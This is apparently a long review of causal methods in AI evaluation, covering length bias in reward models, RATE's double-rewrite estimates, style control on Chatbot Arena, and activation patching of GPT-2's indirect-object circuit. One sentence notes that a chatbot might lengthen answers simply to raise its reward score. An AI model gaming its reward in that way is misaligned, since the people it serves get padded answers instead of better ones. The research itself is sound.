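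Shen and colleagues plotted the scores of 4,000 answers against their lengths and found that longer answers tended to score higher. They concluded that the reward model had learned length as a shortcut, partly because annotators tend to favour long answers. That may be true, but a reward model that ignores length can produce the same plot. Suppose it gives two points for a correct answer and nothing for length. If 70% of long answers and 40% of short ones are correct, the long ones will score 0.6 points higher on average. The confounder here is the writer's care, which makes answers both longer and more accurate. Topic can also be a confounder, since some questions need more explanation and are also easier to answer well.

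The correlation between length and reward can even change sign depending on the subject. In mathematics, *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) found that ordinary reward models gave longer answers lower scores, perhaps because harder problems need longer solutions. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.47 in models trained to have no length bias. We can't tell from these correlations whether the training failed or the longer answers were better.

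Removing the correlation between reward and length can do harm if longer answers tend to be better. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes two corrections that made reward less dependent on length but also made the models worse at predicting people's choices. On prompts where people preferred the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled. Shen and colleagues' remedy trains a small second model on noisy text to absorb the length signal, then discards it. They cite a flatter plot of reward against length as part of their evidence, but even a perfect reward model would show a slope if the longer answers in the sample were better.

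### Rewriting an answer twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, define the effect of an attribute such as length as

E[R(Y(1)) − R(Y(0))],

where R is the reward, and Y(1) and Y(0) are two versions of one answer that differ only in the attribute. A dataset contains only one version, so they ask GPT-4o to write the other and change nothing else. Like the edits to restaurant reviews, its rewrites are imperfect.

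In their clearest example, the attribute is whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not matter. The researchers added typos to 30% of the words in reviews that start with a vowel and left the other reviews unchanged. GPT-4o corrects typos even when nobody asks it to. The table gives the scores that a reward model called FsfairX assigned to two reviews.

| | Starts with a vowel | Starts with a consonant |
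|---|---|---|
| Original | −7.6 | −5.2 |
| Rewrite to the other kind of letter | −5.6 | −5.2 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | −5.6 | −5.1 |
| Vowel effect with one rewrite | −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0 | −5.2 − (−5.2) = 0 |
| Vowel effect with two rewrites | −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0 | −5.2 − (−5.1) = −0.1 |

Comparing the two originals directly would give an effect of −2.4. In the first column, the original has typos and the rewrite does not, so the typos account for the −2.0. Neither rewrite has typos, so their difference is 0. In the second column, GPT-4o changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend" to start with a vowel, then to "My ex-girlfriend" to start with a consonant again. Both rewrites say "ex-girlfriend", so that change cancels too.

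RATE averages these two-rewrite differences over a dataset. If Re(y, w) is a rewrite of answer y that gives the attribute the value w, the difference is

- R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)) for an answer that has the attribute, and
- R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) for an answer that lacks it.

The average within each group estimates the effect for that kind of answer. The overall effect is the mean of the two averages, weighted by group size. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost the researchers about $60.

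### When the cancellation is exact

Reber and colleagues divide a text into the attribute W, features Z that a rewrite never changes, such as the topic, and features ξ that it may change, such as spelling. They make two assumptions:

- The rewriter draws the new ξ from the same distribution in both directions, whatever the text was like before.
- The reward is a sum, g(W, Z) + h(ξ), so a typo costs the same whether or not the text has the attribute.

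For an answer with W = 1, the first rewrite has the reward g(0, Z) + h(ξ′) and the second has g(1, Z) + h(ξ″). Their difference is

g(1, Z) − g(0, Z) + h(ξ″) − h(ξ′).

The last two terms cancel on average because ξ′ and ξ″ come from the same distribution, leaving only the effect of W. If the rewriter always leaves ξ in the same state, the two terms cancel in every text. With only one rewrite, the leftover term is h(ξ) − h(ξ′), where ξ is the original spelling, and it need not average to zero.

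The first assumption fails if each pass improves the text a little more. Suppose typos cost a review two points and each rewrite fixes half of those that remain, so the penalty goes from 2 to 1 to 0.5. If the review starts with a vowel, the error is −1 with one rewrite and +0.5 with two. If it starts with a consonant, the signs reverse. The errors cancel in the average when the two groups are the same size and have equally many typos, but not when the typos are concentrated in one group. Reber and colleagues present their theorem only as proof that the method works under some conditions.

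### Tests with a known effect

In the full vowel test, the researchers varied how many words had typos. The true effect should have stayed at zero. As typos became more frequent, both the naive comparison of originals and the one-rewrite estimate fell further below zero, while the two-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

A second test measured the effect of length on DistilBERT, a classifier that judges whether a text is positive. The researchers built eleven sets of about 9,000 film reviews. In the first set, half of the positive and half of the negative reviews were long. In the last, all the positive reviews were long and all the negative ones were short. Length should have almost no effect on this classifier, and the true effect should be the same whatever the mix of reviews. The naive estimate rose steadily, because in the last set it compares positive reviews with negative ones.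 Both rewriting methods gave estimates near zero, though the one-rewrite estimate drifted downwards and RATE's did not.

A method that always returned zero would pass both of these tests. The researchers therefore also estimated an effect they expected to be positive, that of helpfulness on the scores of ArmoRM, another reward model. As they made the helpful answers in the sample more complex, the naive estimate grew, while RATE's remained roughly constant. Nobody knew the true size of this effect, so the test is evidence that RATE's estimate is stable, but not that it is accurate.

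### Length in real reward models

Reber and colleagues then applied both methods to several leading reward models. The naive estimates for length, complexity and helpfulness were much larger than RATE's, and those for sentiment were smaller. The researchers suggest that length bias may be mostly an artefact of naive evaluation. One model, from the company NCSOFT, was meant to correct biases in FsfairX, including length bias. By RATE's estimate, the model improved on FsfairX less than the naive estimate indicated, and it may have started to penalise complexity.

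Their published examples allow a rough check of the effect's size. They print ArmoRM's scores for eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations, and for both rewrites of each. The naive difference between the four long and four short originals is 0.014, on a scale where these answers score between 0.08 and 0.14. The next table gives the average effects of length calculated from the rewrites.

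| | Four short originals | Four long originals | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rewrite | 0.029 | 0.009 | 0.019 |
| Two rewrites | 0.004 | 0.000 | 0.002 |

The longer version scores higher in all eight cases with one rewrite, but with two rewrites it scores higher in five and lower in three. The 0.002 estimate has a standard error of about 0.003, so eight answers are too few to establish whether any effect remains.

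Rewriting an answer twice does not restore the original. On average, the two rewrites raised the scores of short originals by 0.025 and lowered those of long ones by 0.009. GPT-4o may be tidying up rough short answers, and when it shortens a long answer, it may drop details that it cannot put back.

RATE's estimate for length therefore depends on what GPT-4o adds and removes. If it drops details from a long original, both rewrites lack them, and the comparison measures the value of extra wording alone. If it adds new facts to a short original and then removes them, their value counts as an effect of length. The assumption that unrequested changes are alike in both directions is more plausible for typos than for length, because lengthening adds material and shortening removes it.

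In another example, an answer of about 70 words explaining why people shake their limbs after stretching scored 0.113. GPT-4o's longer version makes the same points in about 120 words and scored 0.127. GPT-4o then shortened that version to about 55 words, and it scored 0.138. Comparing the original with the longer version gives an effect of +0.013 for length, while comparing the two rewrites gives −0.011. The second rewrite is shorter than the original, so the two comparisons also differ in how much the length changes.

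Reber and colleagues acknowledge that even a correct estimate would not show how a chatbot trained on the reward model will behave. A small bonus for length could still lead the chatbot to write longer answers if adding words is the easiest way to raise its score.

### Comparing an edit with a harmless one

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) criticised rewriting more broadly in *Compared to What?*. They swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions and found that the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they only paraphrased one sentence, it changed its answer in 14.1%. They argue that every edit is a compound treatment, since it changes both the intended attribute and the wording.

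Their remedy is to compare each edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the words. They reanalysed an earlier study that had reported effects of patients' gender and writing style on medical recommendations, and only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. The same method did detect a clear gender bias when the task was to identify a person's occupation from a short biography.

A non-significant difference does not prove that gender has no effect. If the two sets of changed answers were independent, the 0.8-point gap would have a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the test could easily miss a real difference of three points.

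The criticism applies most directly to measures that ignore the direction of a change, such as the share of changed answers or the sensitivities in LIBERTy. RATE averages signed differences, so random changes tend to cancel out. It also compares two rewrites, which removes any constant effect of polishing. But averaging doesn't settle what counts as changing only length. Researchers could lengthen the same answers in different ways, such as repeating points, adding examples or using wordier phrases, and check whether the estimated effects agree.

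Other recent work tries to keep the unrequested changes small. *RewardExplainer* (2026) has a language model find the exact words that show the behaviour being studied. An editing model then changes the text around those words and tries to preserve everything else, including errors and length. *VoirDire* (2026), which uses rewrites to calibrate language models that act as judges, treats accidental changes as error terms and requires them to be small compared with the intended change. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) trains reward models on rewrites but acknowledges that ideal counterfactual texts are unattainable. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) steer a model's internal features to vary a text, then correct statistically for other properties that vary with the one under study.

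### Length and style control in rankings

Regression can adjust for length without any rewriting. Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena, shows people answers from two models and asks which is better. A Bradley–Terry regression turns the votes into a rating for each model. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the organisation behind the site added four features of style to this regression: length, headers, bold text and lists. The probability that model A beats model B becomes

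σ(β_A − β_B + γ · z),

where β_A and β_B are the models' strengths, z lists the differences in style between the two answers, and γ holds the weights that the regression gives them. LMSYS divides each difference by the total for both answers. A gap of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

Length had the largest weight, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 or less for each of the others. On the usual rating scale, where 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten, one unit of the normalised length difference corresponds to 43 points. With style control, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

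Length is a mediator of a model's effect on votes, although LMSYS calls it a confounder. The site chooses the models, whereas people pick their own in the usage logs, and the length of each answer is determined afterwards. Style control therefore changes the estimand. The plain rating measures how often people prefer a model's answers, while the controlled rating is meant to measure how often they would if the answers had the same style.

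That second quantity is harder to identify, because something unmeasured may affect both the length of an answer and the vote. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better. Suppose the two models that show their working on 80% and 30% of prompts give answers of only two lengths, long with working and short without it. If an answer with working beats one without it in 70% of votes, and votes otherwise split evenly, A wins 60% of the time. But the regression assigns the whole advantage to length and gives the models equal ratings.

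Controlling the rating for length removes a real advantage if voters liked the working in longer answers, but it removes a bias if they ignored the working and just liked long answers. The votes and lengths would be the same in both cases. Researchers could distinguish the two by randomly showing voters either a short answer or a version of it padded without adding any working. Formatting is easier to test because a program can remove bold text and headers without changing any words. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of this kind.

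The regression approach came from AlpacaEval, a ranking in which a language model is the judge. Length control has the same weakness there, since the judge may prefer a long answer for its content. Frauen and colleagues describe methods that use a small sample of human judgements to correct a large number of model judgements. These methods align the judge with the human sample, including any human preference for length.

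### Style-controlled rankings in 2025 and 2026

*RSI Arena* (2026) reports that style control has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025, and it uses the same method for its own ratings. RSI Arena's weight for length was 0.169 in one stage of voting (95% interval −0.036 to 0.370) and 0.394 in the next (95% interval 0.242 to 0.559). LMSYS's 0.249 lies within both intervals, though only just within the second, so these votes don't show whether the preference for length changed.

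Several other rankings use similar adjustments. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) controls for style, and *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) fits models with and without style features to votes from the French site Compar:IA. For programming assistants, *Copilot Arena* (2025) adjusts for the length of a suggestion and the time it takes to appear. The assistants stayed in much the same tiers after this adjustment, so length and speed explain little of that ranking.

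Each regression adjusts only for features that somebody thought to include. In March 2026, Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary chat sessions into comparisons between two random models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records two new biases in these votes. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the earlier replies in the conversation. In May, Arena added a regression term for each bias, though placing the answers at random could remove the first on average without one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticises private testing and selective reporting by developers. Style control can't correct for these either, because they affect which results reach the leaderboard.

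Sensitivity analysis could show how much an unmeasured feature would have to matter to change a result, but Frauen and colleagues say that adapting it to evaluating language models is still largely an open problem. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) applies one such method, from the economist Emily Oster, to a trend over time in human votes. The trend is 1.71 percentage points a month without controls and 1.57 with controls for the prompt and conversation, including prompt length. The method estimates how strongly unmeasured causes would have to be related to the trend, compared with the measured ones, to reduce it to zero.

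The answer depends on how much of the variation in votes a complete set of controls could explain. The measured controls explain 2%. If a complete set would explain 2.6%, the hidden causes would have to be 35.9 times as strongly related to the trend as the measured ones. If it would explain 5%, they would have to be 7.1 times as strongly related. By the same formula, if it would explain about 23%, hidden causes only as strongly related to the trend as the measured ones would be enough.

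## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2

In the earlier cases, nobody could record the hidden causes, such as a reader's taste or a diner's mood. In a language model, a researcher can read every number the network computes, change any of them, and rerun the rest of the calculation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats a network as a structural causal model whose variables are the internal values and whose arrows are the network's own connections. Engineers built those connections, so researchers also know the graph. It is therefore not obvious that an unmeasured confounder can exist here.

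A researcher who only reads the values still faces confounding. The input influences everything that follows it, so two internal values can rise and fall together because both depend on the same word. Setting a value removes this problem, just as do(M = A) removed the arrow from difficulty to the router's choice. The researcher then knows exactly what effect the change has for that input. It is harder to work out what this effect implies about the network when nobody is interfering with it.

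### One sentence and one patch

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. An attention head takes information from earlier words and adds it to a running record for the current word, called the residual stream. Each layer also has a block of neurons, called an MLP, that processes each word's record separately.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Anna and Paul went to the station, Paul gave a ticket to". The natural next word is "Anna", the indirect object. The researchers generated the sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

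The network gives every possible next word a score called a logit. The logit of "Anna" minus the logit of "Paul" is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Across 100,000 sentences, this logit difference averaged 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

Activation patching shows how much one component contributes to that difference:

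1. Run the network on the original sentence and record the logit difference.
2. Run it on a sentence with the same structure but three unrelated names, such as "When Laura and Simon went to the station, Peter gave a ticket to", and store the internal values.
3. Run the original sentence again, but replace one head's output with its stored value and let all later components recompute.
4. Subtract the new logit difference from the old one.

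No name occurs twice in the second sentence, so the patched head no longer supplies information about which name is repeated. If the logit difference falls sharply, the head's usual output mattered. The researcher sees both potential outcomes for the same sentence, which the router's engineer could never do for a customer.

Wang and colleagues mostly used a finer version called path patching. It passes the stored value only to chosen later components and freezes the other heads at their original values, which isolates a head's direct effect on those components.

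### Twenty-six heads

Working backwards from the output, they arrived at a circuit of 26 of the network's 144 heads, in seven classes.

| Class | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2 | Copy information about a word to the word after it |
| Duplicate Token | 3 | Signal at the second "Paul" that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction | 4 | Produce the same signal, using the Previous Token heads |
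| S-Inhibition | 4 | Turn the Name Movers' attention away from the repeated subject, "Paul" |
| Name Mover | 3 | Copy the remaining name, "Anna", to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Copy a name when the Name Movers are missing |

Separate experiments support these descriptions. On average, the Name Movers placed 59% of their attention on the indirect object. The researchers also calculated what each of these heads would output if it attended fully to a single name. That name was among the five highest-scoring words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

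For the S-Inhibition heads, they separated two signals, one for the position of the repeated name and one for its identity. They patched in outputs from sentences that kept or reversed the position, and kept, randomised or reversed the identity. The logit difference came out close to

2.31 × position + 0.99 × identity,

where each term is +1 for the original signal and −1 for the reversed one, and identity is 0 for an unrelated name. With both reversed, the measured value was −3.16, so the network favoured "Paul" almost as strongly as it had favoured "Anna".

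Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict when the network would fail. If the network finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating the other name should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Anna had a good day" before the final clause, the network favoured the wrong name in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "Paul" instead, the figure was 0.4%. This is good evidence because the inputs were outside the original set, though Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit.

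The researchers measured faithfulness by disabling every head outside the circuit. The logit difference fell by 0.46, leaving the circuit with 87% of the full network's performance. But a smaller circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full network's logit difference. A researcher who relied on faithfulness alone would therefore have no reason to look for the other 13 heads in the larger circuit.

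### When removing a cause changes nothing

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads by disabling all three Name Movers at once. The logit difference dropped by only 5%, although they had expected the network to fail. Other heads had started to copy the name. The Negative Name Movers also reduced the logit difference less than before, and one of them began to increase it.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a Name Mover adds M = 3 to the logit difference, and a backup head adds B = 3 − M. The total is M + B = 3, all from the Name Mover. If a researcher sets M to 0, B rises to 3 and the total stays at 3. If she also holds B at its original value of 0, the total falls to 0.

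The Name Mover's total effect is therefore zero and its direct effect is 3. The backup head is a mediator because removing the Name Mover affects the output partly through it. Both measurements are correct, but a researcher who concludes from the zero total effect that the Name Mover does nothing has chosen the wrong estimand. Path patching measures the direct effect by freezing the other heads.

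Only four of GPT-2's eight backup heads resemble Name Movers. Two others attend equally to both names, and the remaining two attend mainly to the subject. Wang and colleagues suspect that the backup heads arise from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of the network, but they did not test this.

Redundancy also weakens faithfulness as a test. They describe a network with two identical circuits, either of which is enough to produce the answer. A researcher who finds only one of them has a perfectly faithful circuit and half of the explanation. They therefore added a completeness test, which removes the same set of heads K from the circuit C and from the full network M, then compares their average logit differences F:

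|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|.

In the two-circuit example, removing all the known circuit's components leaves nothing of that circuit, but the full model can still do the task using the second circuit, so the gap in performance is large.

The gap was small when K was a random set or a whole class of heads. When the researchers built K one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed several classes and had no clear interpretation. The network can therefore do much of the task by routes that the circuit omits and the study does not identify.

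The circuit also omits the MLPs, which Wang and colleagues left intact. Disabling any one of them except the first did little harm, but disabling all the MLPs after the first made the network unable to do the task.

### Ways to disable a head

A head always outputs something, so disabling it means choosing a replacement for that output. Zero is the simplest choice, but later components may depend on the head's average output, and zero can put them in a state that no real sentence produces. Wang and colleagues found that using zero gave noisy results and used averages instead.

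They took the averages from sentences with the same grammar but three different names. Every sentence in the task repeats one name, so an average over those sentences would still contain the signal that a name is repeated.

Whether a circuit passes can depend on what replaces the outputs of the heads outside it. Suppose one of those heads outputs 2 on all these sentences, and a head inside the circuit passes on the name only when it receives that 2. The circuit scores 100% if the outside outputs are replaced with their averages, which preserve the 2, and 0% if they are replaced with zeros. Using zeros requires the circuit to do the whole task, whereas using averages requires it only to tell the names apart.

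Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices in such a test:

- the size of the units, such as layers, heads or neurons
- whether to replace a unit's whole output, a single connection or a complete path
- the replacement value
- the word positions at which to replace it
- whether to destroy information in a normal run or restore it in a corrupted one
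- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it.

In a comparison of seven earlier studies, no two made the same choices. Wang and colleagues specified their circuit by its connections but tested it by replacing whole heads. That test lets the circuit's heads influence each other through connections outside the circuit.

When Miller and colleagues varied these choices for the indirect-object circuit and two others, small changes often altered the scores significantly. They conclude that a faithfulness score depends on the researcher's method as well as the circuit. The 87% therefore applies to only one kind of replacement and cannot be compared directly with a percentage from a study that used another.

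### A patch that creates its own pathway

A property such as name order may not correspond to a single neuron or head. Researchers therefore also patch directions, which are weighted combinations of a component's values. To patch along a direction v of length one, they take the original state h and the source state h′ and compute

h + ((h′ − h) · v) v.

This replaces the part of the state that lies along v and leaves the rest alone.

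Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can mislead. Their toy network turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third, which equals x. The next table shows the result of patching from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1.

| Part replaced | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
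| First value | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second value | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third value | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The first value changes with the input but has no connection to the output, while the second is connected to the output but dormant, because it is always zero. Patching along their combined direction adds 2 to each, and the second value then adds 4 to the output. The patch works as well as replacing the third value, which carries the signal.

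They found the same pattern in GPT-2. The MLP in layer 8 (counting from 0) lies between the S-Inhibition heads and the Name Movers, and Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it. The MLP has 3,072 internal values but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of its dimensions cannot affect the output. Distributed alignment search was then used to look for the direction that, when patched, best makes the network respond as if the two names had swapped places.

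The table gives the average percentage by which each patch reduced the logit difference. A value above 100% means the network favoured the wrong name on average. In the MLP, the disconnected part of a direction is the part that cannot affect the output. For the residual stream, the researchers used the part that the three Name Movers do not read.

| Location | Direction found | Without its disconnected part | Whole component |
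|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, layer 8 | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

Most of the effect in the MLP depended on the disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the right answer. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks and closely matched the direction to which the Name Movers' attention is most sensitive. Everything the earlier layers compute for that word passes through the residual stream, so the signal cannot bypass the patch.

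Makelov and colleagues tested the directions on new names and templates, so overfitting does not explain the result. They even found a stronger direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

They acknowledge that the toy network can be described another way. The hidden state contributes x to the output along (1, 1, 0)/√2 and −x along (1, −1, 0)/√2, so the network could be computing x − x + x, and the patch could be disturbing one of two pathways that normally cancel. They think such cancellation is unlikely in GPT-2, since every MLP between two communicating heads would probably have to contain it. But they admit that a network's true mechanism is hard to define.

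### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion". They apply the check for a disconnected part to the third value in the toy network, which both sides agree carries the signal. The direction (0, 0, 1) splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along the second part alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20% of the effect remains, so the check would reject a faithful direction.

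By the same calculation, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the faithful one does. This result depends on whether the researcher rescales the remaining part to length one, as the patching formula requires. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the loss larger, but with rescaling both directions keep their full effect. The toy network outputs a single number, so only one direction can affect the output, and removing the disconnected part always leaves that direction. The check is therefore uninformative in this example, but it may still work in GPT-2, where the MLP outputs 768 numbers.

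An unnatural state is also not enough to identify a misleading patch. Real inputs to the toy network always make the first and third values equal, so replacing only the third value gives (1, 0, 5), which no input produces either.

Wu and colleagues also object to the outcome measure. The MLP patch reduced the logit difference by 46.7% but changed the network's answer only 4.2% of the time. They prefer to count changed answers, and take the small number of changes to mean that the search found nothing. In their example, a patch that lowers a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the logit difference without changing the answer.

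Makelov and colleagues defended their measure on the grounds that several components often share a signal. At a typical logit difference of 3.5, their patch reduces the odds in favour of the right name from 33:1 to between 6:1 and 7:1, and three patches of this size would together change the answer. Measuring changes in the logit difference is more useful for finding components that contribute to the output, while counting changed answers is more useful for finding what controls it.

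Neither measure covers the whole task. GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher score than the wrong one in 99.3% of sentences, but the right name's average probability is only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts the network's accuracy at about 80%, presumably because it counts any other next word as a mistake. The logit difference compares only the two names, so it would miss a component that raises both names' scores equally relative to all other words.

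The two teams' measurements agree closely. Wu and colleagues changed the answer in 70% of cases by patching the residual stream after layer 8, and in 4% by patching the MLP. Both teams conclude that the MLP does little to convey name order. They disagree mainly about what to call a patch that makes the MLP convey it.

Wu and colleagues also looked for name order in single heads. No head in layer 8 could change the answer alone, and the two S-Inhibition heads there together changed it in less than 20% of cases. Leaving out either of those two lowered the success rate most, as Wang and colleagues' account would suggest, but the other heads contributed too. In layer 9, the strongest Name Mover also scored 0% alone, and Wu and colleagues needed up to 11 of the 12 heads to get close to the best result. "Name Mover" therefore describes the heads that contribute most, and a researcher who looks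 for the concept in one head may wrongly conclude that the network does not represent it.

### Which of these errors is confounding

The input sentence confounds any claim based only on reading the network's internal values. Wu and colleagues cite a study of GPT-2 XL in which neurons that correlated strongly with a concept had little or no effect when the network used that concept.

Patching removes this problem, so most of the errors described above are not confounding. *Dead Salmons* uses other names for them. Backup heads are a case of overdetermination, in which any one of several pathways is enough to produce the behaviour. An unsuitable metric or replacement value causes a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim. If a researcher considers only single heads but the concept is spread over a whole layer, the explanatory model is misspecified, because no explanation in terms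 of single heads fits well.

The misleading direction involves confounding. In the unpatched toy network, the first hidden value correlates with the output only because the input determines both. The patch turns this correlation into a real effect by using the first value to change the dormant second value. The measured effect of the patch is correct, but it doesn't show that the network normally uses the direction.

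The choice of source sentence can also introduce confounding. If the source sentence changes both the names and their order, the patch transfers both changes. Wang and colleagues could separate position from identity because they had thought of both. But if a researcher picks source sentences by hand and, without noticing, uses more common names in those with the reversed order, the patch may also transfer information about how common the names are, and she will attribute its effect to order. An unmeasured confounder can therefore exist even in a fully recorded network, because the record contains only numbers and the researcher has to decide which human concepts they represent. Drawing the names at random, independently of their order, would on average balance how common the names are across the two orders.

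### How often researchers state their assumptions

In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) argue that papers on the internal mechanisms of networks should state the assumptions behind their causal claims. They list three for activation patching: the chosen components account for every causal pathway, the patch does not activate a dormant pathway, and the metric captures the behaviour being studied. The backup heads violate the first assumption, and the MLP direction violates the second.

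They audited ten papers. None had a section devoted to such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions behind it, and three more did so with caveats. A second audit, of 30 papers, also found no dedicated section.

The ten papers were selected deliberately and coded by only one person, so the counts do not estimate how common the problem is. For the other 30, two coders saw only the title, abstract and publication details. These rarely show whether a paper contains a particular section, so the figure of 0 out of 30 adds little.

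The coders also disagreed often. Cohen's kappa measures agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. It was 0.26 for whether a paper disclosed its assumptions and 0.43 for whether it used a score in their place. Under a strict rule, 19 papers used a score this way, and under a looser one, 26 did.

The audit is also unreliable about the indirect-object study. It lists 10 heads as patched by Wang and colleagues, although their circuit has 26. It also records no test that could have proved them wrong, but their completeness test could have, and they reported that the circuit failed the hardest version of it.

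Lin and Liu's proposal does not depend on these counts. They want authors to number their assumptions, test or stress at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if it failed. For the indirect-object circuit, a numbered list would have put the 3.09 gap next to the assumption it contradicts. The circuit paper's abstract mentions remaining gaps but does not give their size. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the field's standards as still evolving and proposes a common framework for evaluating its claims.

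## Small and random networks that admit many explanations

Wang and colleagues tested a few candidate circuits for the indirect-object task, but the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form more than 10⁴³ subsets. Nobody knows how many of those would have passed the same tests. To count every circuit that passes, a researcher needs a network small enough for a computer to test every subset.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks of this size to compute logic functions. Their main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output.

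A full explanation of such a network consists of an algorithm and a location for each of its steps. Researchers can search for the two in either order, and Méloux and colleagues tried both:

- Circuit first: they removed every possible combination of neurons and connections and ran what was left as a separate network. A circuit passes if it makes no errors on the XOR test data. They then looked for ways to label each neuron in the circuit with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matches its activations.
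- Algorithm first: they started with a formula for XOR, such as "A or B, but not both", and looked for neurons that could hold its intermediate steps. A placement passes if swapping those neurons' values between inputs always has the effect that the formula predicts.

The circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 536 valid labellings each, or 45,543 in total. Méloux and colleagues tried only two formulas in the algorithm-first search, and both fitted, with 159 placements in total. They call two explanations incompatible if the explanations propose different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. Most of these explanations are incompatible by that definition.

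### A network worked by hand

An even smaller, invented network with two hidden neurons, u and v, shows how this happens. Neuron u adds the inputs A and B. Neuron v adds them, subtracts 0.5, and outputs 0 if the result is negative. The network then computes 3u − 4v and answers 1 if this is above 0.5.

| Inputs | u | v | 3u − 4v | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
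| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

Each neuron takes three values but a logic gate has only two, so the researcher has to decide where to draw the line. If she draws it between 0 and 1, u is OR. If she draws it between 1 and 2, u is AND. She has the same choice for v. Two labellings fit all four inputs:

- u is OR, v is AND, and the answer is "u and not v".
- u is AND, v is OR, and the answer is "v and not u".

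The recorded activations fit both labellings equally well, but an interchange intervention can distinguish them. The researcher patches one neuron's value from a source input into a run on a base input, makes the same swap in the algorithm, and compares the two answers.

Suppose the researcher runs the network on the base input (0, 0) but replaces u with its value from the source input (1, 1). The network now has u = 2 and v = 0, so 3u − 4v = 6 and it outputs 1. If u represents OR, the algorithm has OR = 1 and AND = 0, and also outputs 1. If u represents AND, the algorithm has AND = 1 and OR = 0, and outputs 0, which doesn't match the network.

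Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of base and source pairs for which the network and the algorithm agree. Four inputs make 16 pairs. Labelling u as OR scores 16 out of 16, and so does labelling v as AND. Labelling u as AND scores only 6, for the pairs where the swap leaves u unchanged.

This test comes from the theory of causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the network's states can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that corresponding interventions on the two have matching effects. A researcher can then change a step in the algorithm and know what the corresponding change in the network will do.

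But the same step can get a perfect score in more than one place in the network. Suppose the network has two identical copies of u, each with a weight of 1.5 instead of 3. Swapping either copy alone still gives the algorithm's answer for all 16 pairs, and so does swapping both. The researcher could therefore report that OR is in the first copy, in the second, or in the two together.

### How different the explanations are

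Méloux and colleagues describe a second XOR network in more detail. It has 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 labellings. They list all 24 labellings for one of these circuits.

Many of the 24 labellings are nearly the same. For example, a neuron is labelled OR in some and a copy of one of its inputs in others. The two gates differ only on a combination of input values that never occurs when the network runs normally. If we count labellings as the same when they give every neuron the same value on every input, only six remain. These six differ on what the network computes, because in three of them a certain neuron shows whether at least one input is 0, and in the other three it shows whether both are.

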